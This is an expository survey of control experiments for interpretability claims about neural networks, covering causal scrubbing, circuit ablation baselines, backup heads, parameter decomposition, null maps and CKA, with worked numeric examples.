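*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the paper tested 24 hypotheses about that order. Correct hypotheses had a loss of about zero, and the loss generally rose as the hypotheses became more wrong. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject many false hypotheses.

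It failed on a program that was meant to add a list of numbers but always gave an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores this last number, so the test replaced it with the last number from another random list:

| Original last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
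| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error after replacement is (2 + 2 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled answers gave an average error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%. The false hypothesis gets a perfect score because the replacement corrects the program's mistake in some cases and doubles it in others.

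This cancellation is possible because the program is imperfect. If its answers had been correct, the replacement would have produced an error of 2 in half the cases and raised the average error from 0 to 1. Checking each case separately also reveals the problem, because the error changes by 2 in half the cases even though the average stays the same.

Causal scrubbing compares averages by design. If part of a network's behaviour is noise, a hypothesis may explain its average performance without explaining every fluctuation, and a case-by-case comparison would penalise the hypothesis for that. A reader of *Practical Pitfalls* objected that a mechanism with no effect on average performance in one dataset may matter in another. An average may therefore be enough for a claim about overall performance, but a claim that the network ignores a particular input should hold case by case.

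One of the developers of causal scrubbing described it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and pointed out that false hypotheses can make true predictions. They also suggested searching for the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. This would prevent the cancellation here, though a worst-case score may be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

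Even without cancellation, causal scrubbing checks each part of a hypothesis only by its inputs and outputs. A hypothesis that treats a whole sorting procedure as one part can pass no matter which sorting method the network uses. Splitting the procedure into smaller steps makes the hypothesis more specific and gives the test more chances to reject it.

### Building false hypotheses that are hard to reject

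A false hypothesis is a demanding control only if it resembles the true one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty metrics on ten systems with known explanations, including circuits, a simulated gas and a small transformer. It also includes six tests in which a false explanation either matches the true one in ordinary observations or fails only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the false explanation in two of the six tests.

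The paper's own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six false explanations. It compares the explanation with the system after many interventions, including some on parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Without the interventions on those parts, it missed two.

The number of interventions needed to detect a false hypothesis depends on how often it is wrong. Méloux and colleagues tested a transformer that ranks the items in a list, using a hypothesis that failed only when the first item was the smallest. In a list of 10 items, that is one time in ten, and about 25 interventions were enough to detect the error 95% of the time. By the same rule, an error that appears once in 1,000 inputs would take about 2,500. The metric also takes the alignment map as given, so it may still accept a false algorithm if the map is complicated enough to make it fit.

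## Testing claims that a part is necessary

Before calling a part necessary or unnecessary, researchers have to rule out other causes of the ablation result. A small drop in performance, as with the supposed carry dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, does not prove that the part is unnecessary. A large drop may occur because the ablation would hurt performance on almost any task.

### Generic damage and random circuits

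Suppose a model is 90% accurate at addition, and ablating its proposed addition circuit cuts this to 30%. Ablating a random set of components of the same size only cuts it to 75%, so the circuit matters more for addition than most parts. But if ablating the circuit for science questions cuts addition accuracy to 32%, only 2 points of the damage are specific to the addition circuit. The random set controls for the amount removed, while the other task's circuit controls for parts that every task needs.

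Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied the random comparison to six published circuits. Two came from synthetic Tracr models with known circuits. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers:

- the indirect-object circuit
- an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern
- a greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
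- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation

Three strict tests compared each circuit with an ideal one:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
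- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. A connection in the original circuit fails if removing it has no more effect than this.

Shi and colleagues also used two looser tests that compare the proposed circuit with random circuits. They built each random circuit from random paths between the model's input and output, adding paths until it reached the required size. To pass the sufficiency test, the proposed circuit had to match the full model more closely than random circuits did. To pass the partial necessity test, removing it had to do more damage than removing random circuits. The null hypothesis in both tests was that the proposed circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to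 beat at least 96 to pass.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity, random circuits from outside the circuit | Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
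| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The four circuits from trained models were far from random. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real differences.

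In the partial necessity test, replacing the whole model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. This happened when the replacements came from a similar prompt with key words changed, but not when they were zeros. It may be because replacing everything runs the model on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

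Another task's circuit is a stricter control than a random set of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each. But it did hardly more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another.

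The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The random sets were a weak control because they were drawn from outside the circuit being tested and so could not include these shared components. Addition was an exception, as ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

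Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Typically only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit were also in the whole task's circuit, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and MLP layers. Li and Subramani also point out that models may work by sharing components, since one operation can serve many tasks. A shared component can be necessary for addition without explaining how the model does addition in particular.

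### Redundancy

Backup heads can make an important head look unimportant when a researcher ablates one head at a time. Suppose head B is a backup for head A:

| Heads ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| A | 2.8 |
| B | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

Ablating B has no effect while A is present, but lowers the score by 2.3 once A has been ablated. Ablating an irrelevant head would have no effect in either case. Ablating parts together is therefore the natural control for redundancy, which single ablations systematically miss. Most circuit searches use noising, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that such searches cannot recover a complete OR gate.

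In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) jointly ablated heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

To find backups, they ablated every other head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. The best score computed from the intact model alone reached 0.67.

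Removing any three important heads might have exposed the same backups. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the model's output. With these sets the area fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. In another control, they ablated the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell sharply, which confirms that the backups were responsible for the repair.

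Their result has two limits. The researcher must already know the main heads. Also, earlier researchers had identified the eight backups with a closely related measurement, so the 0.94 partly reflects agreement between two similar methods.

### Cancellation and the size of an ablation

A small drop can also occur without a backup. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron subtracts 40% of what the first one adds. Together they add 5 − 2 = 3. Ablating the first neuron removes both its 5 and the later neuron's subtraction of 2, so the score falls by only 3. The later neuron follows the same rule throughout, even though it seems to compensate for the ablation.

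Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair works this way. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect. They changed these core neurons by degrees and measured how much later parts contributed to the verdict. Their scale for an ablation is

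λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

where a is the core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, m the midpoint of the two, and v the value the researcher puts in. The intact model has λ = 1, and λ = 0 removes the neuron's information about truth. At λ = −1 the neuron behaves as if the statement had the opposite truth value.

Suppose a is 4 and a′ is 2, so m is 3. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which gives λ = 2(0 − 3) / 2 = −3. This reverses the neuron's signal rather than just removing it, and the reversed signal is three times as strong as one from a real statement. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives λ = −0.5. The two ablations can therefore produce different drops for the same neuron.

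A backup that switches on only when needed would stay flat and then rise as λ falls. A part that always opposes the core neuron should change in a straight line:

contribution = constant + γ × λ

The slope γ is negative for a part that opposes the core neuron and positive for one that passes its signal on. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

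Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other parts. Other smooth curves might also fit the results. But in the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal, which conflicts with the description of such heads as dormant backups. Complete removal cannot distinguish cancellation from dormant backup, because both predict a small drop. The control for cancellation is therefore to ablate by several amounts.

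### Sensitivity to the ablation method

Two years earlier, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had shown how far circuit scores depend on the ablation. They listed six choices a researcher makes:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what value to put in
- which token positions to change
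- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

In the original work, the indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating every token position.

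The circuit's percentage score even depended on whether scores were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Scores also varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

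An example from Miller and colleagues shows why no ablation is correct for every purpose. A small Tracr model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the connection's value with the value from another input of the same length changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes the position and breaks the calculation. Three automated searches had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined that circuit using the same kind of ablation as the searches.

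Necessity is therefore relative to what the ablation removes, so a report that a part is necessary should say which ablation it used.

### Misplaced ablations and measures that cannot move

Sometimes the ablation does not remove the intended part. A transformer places the outputs of a layer's attention heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Suppose two heads output a and b, and the matrix turns these into a + b and a − b. Setting a to 0 before the mixing ablates the first head and leaves b and −b. Setting the first number to 0 after the mixing leaves 0 and a − b, which still depends on both heads.

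Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and measured its effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to copy the last word of a repeated four-word sequence. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the misplaced ablation were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two methods' five most important heads did not overlap. Huang's remedy is an automated check that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's output before the mixing and changes nothing else there.

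The measure of performance can also miss an ablation's effect. GPT-2 Small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task its accuracy was 99.5%, and an ablation can make the right answer much less likely without changing which answer ranks first. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy is unchanged, but the log-probability falls by ln(0.95 / 0.60), or about 0.46. Huang therefore used log-probability, which could still vary on both tasks.

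Huang also chose the five most important heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. On the test prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average. The average drop was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind did as much damage as the chosen five.

The top five heads were bound to beat random heads in this comparison, whether they were important only for copying or for everything, because the ranking of heads was almost identical on the two sets of prompts. When Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic, the advantage over random heads was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078), nor was it significant in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The heads have a reproducible effect, but there is little evidence that it is specific to copying.

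### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

The controls so far add comparisons to an ablation after the researcher has chosen the parts. Parameter decomposition makes a demanding ablation test part of the search for them. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains a second network to assign every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. Removing all or some of a part with g = 0 should leave the output unchanged, while a part with g = 1 has to stay.

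During training, each part's weights are multiplied by a mask drawn at random from the range [g, 1]:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

If g = 1, the mask is always 1. If g = 0.3, it can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and if g = 0, anything from 0 to 1. The masked parts add up to a new weight matrix W′, which should behave like the original W:

masked reconstruction loss = average of D(output with W, output with W′)

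D measures the difference between the two outputs. For language models it is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Setting every g to 1 would give a perfect score, so the method adds a penalty that pushes the importances towards 0.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain why it isn't enough to remove all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose A adds 5 to an output and B subtracts 5:

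| Mask on A | Mask on B | Combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

If removing two parts together doesn't change a network's output but removing only one does, a test that removes everything at once could label both parts unimportant even though the network depends on them. Every combination of parts labeled unimportant must therefore be removable without changing the output.

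The rule also excludes a more extreme false explanation, a lookup table with a separate part for every training input. Each part is designed to produce the right output on its own and is marked as important only for its input. Keeping only the part for a given input would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the explanation fails once the masks restore some of the other parts, because those parts interfere with the output.

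A part can count as causally important even if the network works without it, so causal importance differs from necessity in the usual sense. Suppose A and B are the two inputs to an OR gate. They cannot both have an importance of 0, since some masks would then remove both. The rule allows either input to have an importance of 1 and the other 0, and the penalty on importance favours marking only one. The other input can then count as unimportant, even though it is an equally capable backup.

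### How strong an adversary should be

Random masking rarely produces the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the masks step by step, within the limits set by the causal importances, to change the output as much as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The result had about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were used per token.

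With random masks, the model's prediction loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did much more damage:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 possible tokens would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8, if the calculation starts from the original model's predictions. After 160 steps, the masked model does worse than this uniform guessing, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts clearly matter.

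But a true explanation might also fail against a strong enough adversary. Networks can contain more circuits than neurons, and the inactive circuits then add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each contribute 0.01 to the output, half of them positively and half negatively. In the intact model, these contributions cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.09. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions changes it by 500 × 0.01 = 5, even if the explanation is right about which circuits the network is using.

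Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by making the adversary choose one setting of r for each part and use it on a whole batch of 128 passages, each 512 tokens long. The noise pattern differs between inputs, so the adversary cannot exploit it on all of them with a shared setting. But if two parts cancel on many inputs, the same setting will make them fail each time.

They haven't settled how many steps an explanation should survive, but they suggest considering which ablations people would actually carry out. For example, someone who removes the parts involved in biology wants the model to behave normally on other subjects. Those parts are unlikely to match the noise pattern of some unrelated prompt, so robustness to perfectly tuned masks may be unnecessary. They still expect that much better robustness than theirs is possible.

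The number of steps could also be calibrated on models with known mechanisms. If the true decomposition survives 80 steps but fails at 160, a failure at 160 would be weak evidence against other decompositions of that model. A lookup-table decomposition should fail well before 80 steps. Without this calibration, the divergence of 40.2 shows that the decomposition is fragile, but not how much of the fragility comes from errors rather than noise that a correct decomposition would also contain.

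### What necessity leaves unproved

Even a well-controlled drop does not establish what a part does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compared four kinds of evidence about attention heads:

1. Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
2. A probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
3. Restoring the head's normal activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
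4. Moving the activation into another prompt carries the computation with it.

Passing the first three tests does not guarantee passing the fourth. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke ablated five heads that seemed important for adding and subtracting clock times. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Task information could be read from the heads. Restoring the most important head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

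If this head represented "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But the increase was 1.338 in a control where the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target prompt, so there was no new operation to transfer. The head therefore seems to carry general context from its prompt, which the model may need to answer but which does not select the operation.

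Quirke ran the full test in about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head transferred its computation cleanly. The models could still have a transferable representation of the operation in MLP layers or spread over many heads. The method may also be insensitive, because the tests on attention heads required overriding an explicit instruction. Adding a direction known to represent the task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but it never overrode an explicit instruction.

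## Reconstruction and prediction as separate tests

An explanation can lose information about the activations it describes, or keep that information and still give wrong predictions about what happens next. A metric's reconstruction component scores how well an explanation regenerates an activation or state, and its predictive component scores how well the explanation predicts something further, such as later states, outputs or the effect of an intervention. Quirke's attention head similarly passed the restoration test but failed the transfer test.

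### An empty solution for each component

Let x be the state of a system, such as an activation. An explanation maps x to a shorter description q = Q(x). A decoder D turns q back into a full state, and a law F gives the next description from the current one. The two errors are

reconstruction error = average of ‖x − D(q)‖²

prediction error = average of ‖q′ − F(q)‖²

where q′ is the description of the next state.

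If Q sends every state to zero, q and q′ are always 0. The law F(q) = q then has a prediction error of 0, whatever the system does. But the decoder always receives the same input, so it always returns the same state and reconstructs none of the variation.

If Q copies the whole state, the reconstruction error is 0, but the copy explains nothing because it is as complicated as the system and the only accurate law for it is the system's own. The prediction error under that law is also 0, so adding a prediction score does not rule out the copy. Doing so requires a limit on the size of the description, such as a cap on the number of SAE features active at once.

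The limit has to cover every part of the explanation. If an SAE's error term counts as part of the explanation, a dictionary with no features reconstructs every activation perfectly, because the error term can hold whatever the features leave out.

### The zero map on physical systems

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested the zero map on physical systems governed by known equations. Physicists often look for a few variables that are enough to predict their own future, a property known as closure. The closure test runs the law for the reduced variables by itself and compares the result with their actual behavior. The zero map passes with an error of 0, against a limit of 0.25.

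The main benchmark was a public collection of chaotic systems, which are hard to forecast because small differences in their starting states grow quickly. The zero map passed closure on 124 of the 129 systems. The other five failed numerically because the test converts the reduced state back into a full state at which their equations are undefined. A version of the zero map that needs no conversion passed on all 129. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fitted the laws on one set of trajectories and scored them on another, so overfitting cannot explain these results. More data would not make the zero map fail, because its output is constant and therefore equally predictable on any trajectory.

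The second test measures whether the reduction preserves certain observables, P, which the researcher chooses in advance:

preservation = 1 − (sum of ‖P(D(q)) − P(x)‖²) / (sum of ‖P(x) − P̄‖²)

where P̄ is the average of the observables. The distances use the inverse covariance of the observables, which stops those with large units from dominating. Scores below −1 count as −1, and a reduction needs more than 0.5 to pass.

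Suppose a single observable takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so its squared deviations from the average add up to 2. A reduction that returns 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 has a total squared error of 0.08 and scores 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96. One that always returns the average, 2, has a total squared error of 2 and scores 0. No other constant can score higher, because the average minimizes total squared error. The zero map therefore cannot score above 0, and it failed the preservation test on all 129 chaotic systems.

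To check that the tests also accept good reductions, the researchers built 24 systems with known slow and fast variables. The slow variables were the true reduction. The empty candidates for each system were the zero map, a random set of directions and the fast variables.

| Candidates | Accepted by closure alone | Accepted by both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 72 empty reductions | 47 | 0 |
| 24 true reductions | 24 | 24 |

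Closure alone accepts all of the positive controls but also 47/72 of the null controls. The ratio of these acceptance rates is about 1.5, so a pass is weak evidence. The fast variables can pass because they quickly decay to zero, after which they are as predictable as the zero map.

In a detailed example of one such system, the three empty candidates scored −0.54, 0.18 and −0.50 on preservation. Preservation alone would have rejected all three, so this example shows only why closure needs a second test. A pendulum shows why preservation needs one too. A description that keeps only the pendulum's angle preserves the angle perfectly, but it cannot predict the next angle because the pendulum could be swinging either way.

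The perfect score on true reductions also depended on giving the tests the exact slow variables. When an algorithm had to estimate them, the tests accepted 17 of 24. On the chaotic systems, the tests accepted none of the algorithm's reductions, even when it removed only one dimension. The algorithm could find only linear reductions, which suit these systems poorly. The chaotic benchmark therefore shows that the preservation test rejects empty maps, but all the evidence that it accepts good ones comes from constructed systems.

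### Why the argument applies to neural networks

The same reasoning applies outside physics, whenever a researcher scores a description by how well it predicts its own next value. A network's activations change from layer to layer much as a physical state changes over time, and a description of the activations can become easier to predict by leaving out what varies.

*SJEPA* (Yongchao Huang, 2026) proves a version of this for networks that learn by predicting their own representations. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor forecasts the next vector. If the encoder gives every observation the same vector and the predictor leaves it unchanged, the prediction error is zero. If training also rewards simple laws, no other solution can score better.

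Huang then trained networks to describe a simulated pendulum with two numbers. Without two safeguards, a penalty for losing variation and training on longer forecasts, all three runs learned the law that nothing changes. Their average prediction error was about 1,400 times smaller than that of the networks trained with the safeguards, but the variance of their representations was about 3,700 times smaller. Relative to that variance, their error was about 2.6 times larger. Because the experiment removed both safeguards at once, it does not show which one prevents the collapse in variance.

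A second experiment came close to the copying solution. Huang modelled a pendulum with drag using a readable equation plus a neural network that corrected its errors. The equation had one term for speed and one for gravity, with true coefficients of 1 and −1. With a penalty on large corrections, the fitted coefficients were 0.96 and −0.79. Without it, they shrank to 0.33 and −0.17, and the neural network modelled most of the motion instead. The one-step prediction error was about a quarter lower without the penalty, even though the readable equation explained less. Written explanations scored by reconstruction can have a similar problem if their wording can carry details of an activation without describing them.

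### A similarity score that ignores the mapping

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested mappings between language models. Suppose a researcher claims that a matrix W translates model A's activations into model B's. A common way to compare the two models is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of A and B on the same inputs, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the formula as

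CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The formula does not contain W, so the score is the same for every mapping the researcher might propose. Applying a rotation to the activations before calculating CKA would not help. *Geometric Stability* (2026) has a one-line proof. A rotation matrix U satisfies UUᵀ = I, so

(XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

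Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' activations, and CKA depends on X only through these dot products. This makes CKA useful for comparing networks trained from different random starting points, whose coordinates are not expected to match. But CKA also gives a correct mapping and a rotated version of it the same score.

Held-out R² can detect an incorrect rotation that CKA misses, because it measures how closely the translated activations match the real ones on new data. Suppose both models represent four inputs as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the correct mapping leaves every point in place. A mapping that rotates the points by 90 degrees moves each one to the position of another input. CKA is still 1, but each translated point now has a squared error of 2. The points' average squared distance from their centre is 1, so R² = 1 − 2/1 = −1.

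The experiment used four pairs of Pythia models and layers. It also included an intervention test, which changes model A's activation at one token position, translates the change with W and adds the result to model B. If the mapping is right, the two models' outputs should change in similar ways. A mapping passes if the correlation between the output changes is above 0.2. The table gives medians over the four pairs.

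| Mapping | Held-out R² | CKA | Intervention correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mapping | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Real mapping, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Activations paired at random | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Model B randomly initialised | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

All four real mappings passed the intervention test, and none of the 20 empty ones did. The test's results differed most from held-out fit for the mapping fitted on disjoint text, which preserved the geometry of the trained models but not the semantic content of the input. A mapping can therefore fit well without transferring effects.

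The paper's descriptive test, which accepted a mapping if either R² or CKA was above 0.5, accepted 12 of the 20 empty mappings. CKA alone also accepted 12, while R² alone accepted two. When R² was scored on the same inputs used for fitting, it accepted 80% of empty mappings with eight inputs and 20% with 8,192. More data cannot make CKA more reliable in this way, because CKA is calculated without the mapping.

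For three pairs of protein language models, combining R² with CKA also hid the empty mappings' poor fit and the fact that the R² threshold was too strict for these models. Of the 15 empty mappings, 12 passed, all through CKA. The real mappings had a median R² of only 0.47, so at least two of the three would have failed on R² alone.

The intervention test also needed a control. An earlier version replaced the activations at every position, which pushed both models towards the same common tokens. In that version, a control using random tokens scored 0.70, compared with 0.39 for the real pair. Replacing the activations at only one position removed most of this shared response. The test also requires models that share an output vocabulary, which rules out many comparisons.

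### What a blended score hides

Suppose a metric averages a reconstruction score and a prediction score, each with a maximum of 1. The zero map scores 0 on reconstruction and 1 on prediction, for an average of 0.5. An explanation that scores 0.9 on reconstruction and 0.1 on prediction gets the same average, as does one that scores 0.5 on both, so the average cannot distinguish an empty explanation from a mediocre one.

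Even a pure reconstruction score can blend two quantities. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along one direction. If that direction accounts for a share w of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w × unexplained share along it + (1 − w) × unexplained share elsewhere

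For one SAE on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction held about 99.9% of the variance (w). The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with the dominant direction removed and added it back afterwards, which cut the error in the other directions by about a third on the same model.

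Good reconstruction also does not guarantee good prediction. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the separate effects of SAE features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they removed different combinations of the 16 most active features and measured the model's response. They fitted a simple additive model to some combinations and tested it on others.

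For comparison, they rotated the 16 contributions among themselves in a way that kept their sum the same, so the rotated set reconstructs the same activation from different parts. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left a median of 2% of the variation in the response unexplained with the SAE's own features and 12% with the rotated ones. The SAE's features did better in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. A reconstruction score could not have shown this difference, because the reconstructions were identical.

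*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found a similar separation in 48 crosscoders, which are like SAEs but learn one dictionary for several sets of activations. Replacing a model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions improved the model's tool use for all 48. But the correlation between reconstruction error and the size of the improvement was only 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.36.

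### When a causal score follows reconstruction quality

In other cases, a supposedly causal score is closely tied to reconstruction. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input into a few numbers, called latent dimensions, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured each dimension's causal effect strength (CES) by moving it from three standard deviations below its mean to three above and averaging the absolute change in the decoder's output.

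The 75 trained models covered five designs, five datasets (four of tables and one of simple images) and three random seeds. The correlation between CES and reconstruction error was −0.886, so reconstruction error could account for about 78% of the variance in CES.

The extreme case was the β-VAE, which strongly penalises information in the latent dimensions. On census data its CES was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for a standard VAE, and its reconstruction error was about twice as large. A decoder that ignores its latent dimensions produces the same output for every input, so its reconstructions are poor and barely change when a researcher alters a dimension. A low CES could therefore mean either that one dimension is unimportant or that the whole model has learned little.

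Roy and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction is the mechanism here rather than a confounder. A strong penalty limits what the latent dimensions can hold, which causes both the poor reconstruction and the low CES. They support this with three observations, which are not equally convincing:

- On credit data, three designs had similar reconstruction errors but different CES values. The design with the highest CES, 0.183, also had a slightly higher error than the other two, the opposite of the overall pattern.
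- On the image dataset, all five designs had similar errors, but their CES still differed. Roy and colleagues say that these differences produced 9 of the 11 significant comparisons between designs, but those comparisons pooled all five datasets. The average errors and CES values of the five designs on the image data still have a correlation of about −0.85.
- The designs kept the same order after a statistical correction for reconstruction error, though the differences between them shrank.

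The first and third observations suggest that CES measures something besides reconstruction quality. But readers cannot tell from CES alone how much of the score reflects reconstruction, regardless of whether reconstruction is a mechanism or a confounder. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting reconstruction error alongside CES. A stricter control would compare CES only between models with matched reconstruction errors.

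*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the original study of CES, shows that a model can reconstruct well and still have a low CES. The VQ-VAE, which chooses its latent values from a fixed list of codes, had the lowest reconstruction loss of six designs on the image dataset. Its CES was 0.17, compared with 8.2 for a standard VAE (on a different scale from the later study). The researchers attribute the low score to the intervention, since moving a value continuously makes little sense when the model uses a fixed list. A low CES therefore does not prove that the latent values are unimportant.

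### A control for each component

A metric that combines reconstruction and prediction needs a separate control for each, and an explanation should have to pass both tests. The natural control for a self-prediction score is the zero map. For a reconstruction score, the natural control is a copy that exceeds the size limit or moves information into an unrestricted error term. A claim about a mapping needs a rotated version of that mapping as a control, and causal-effect scores need to be compared at equal reconstruction quality.

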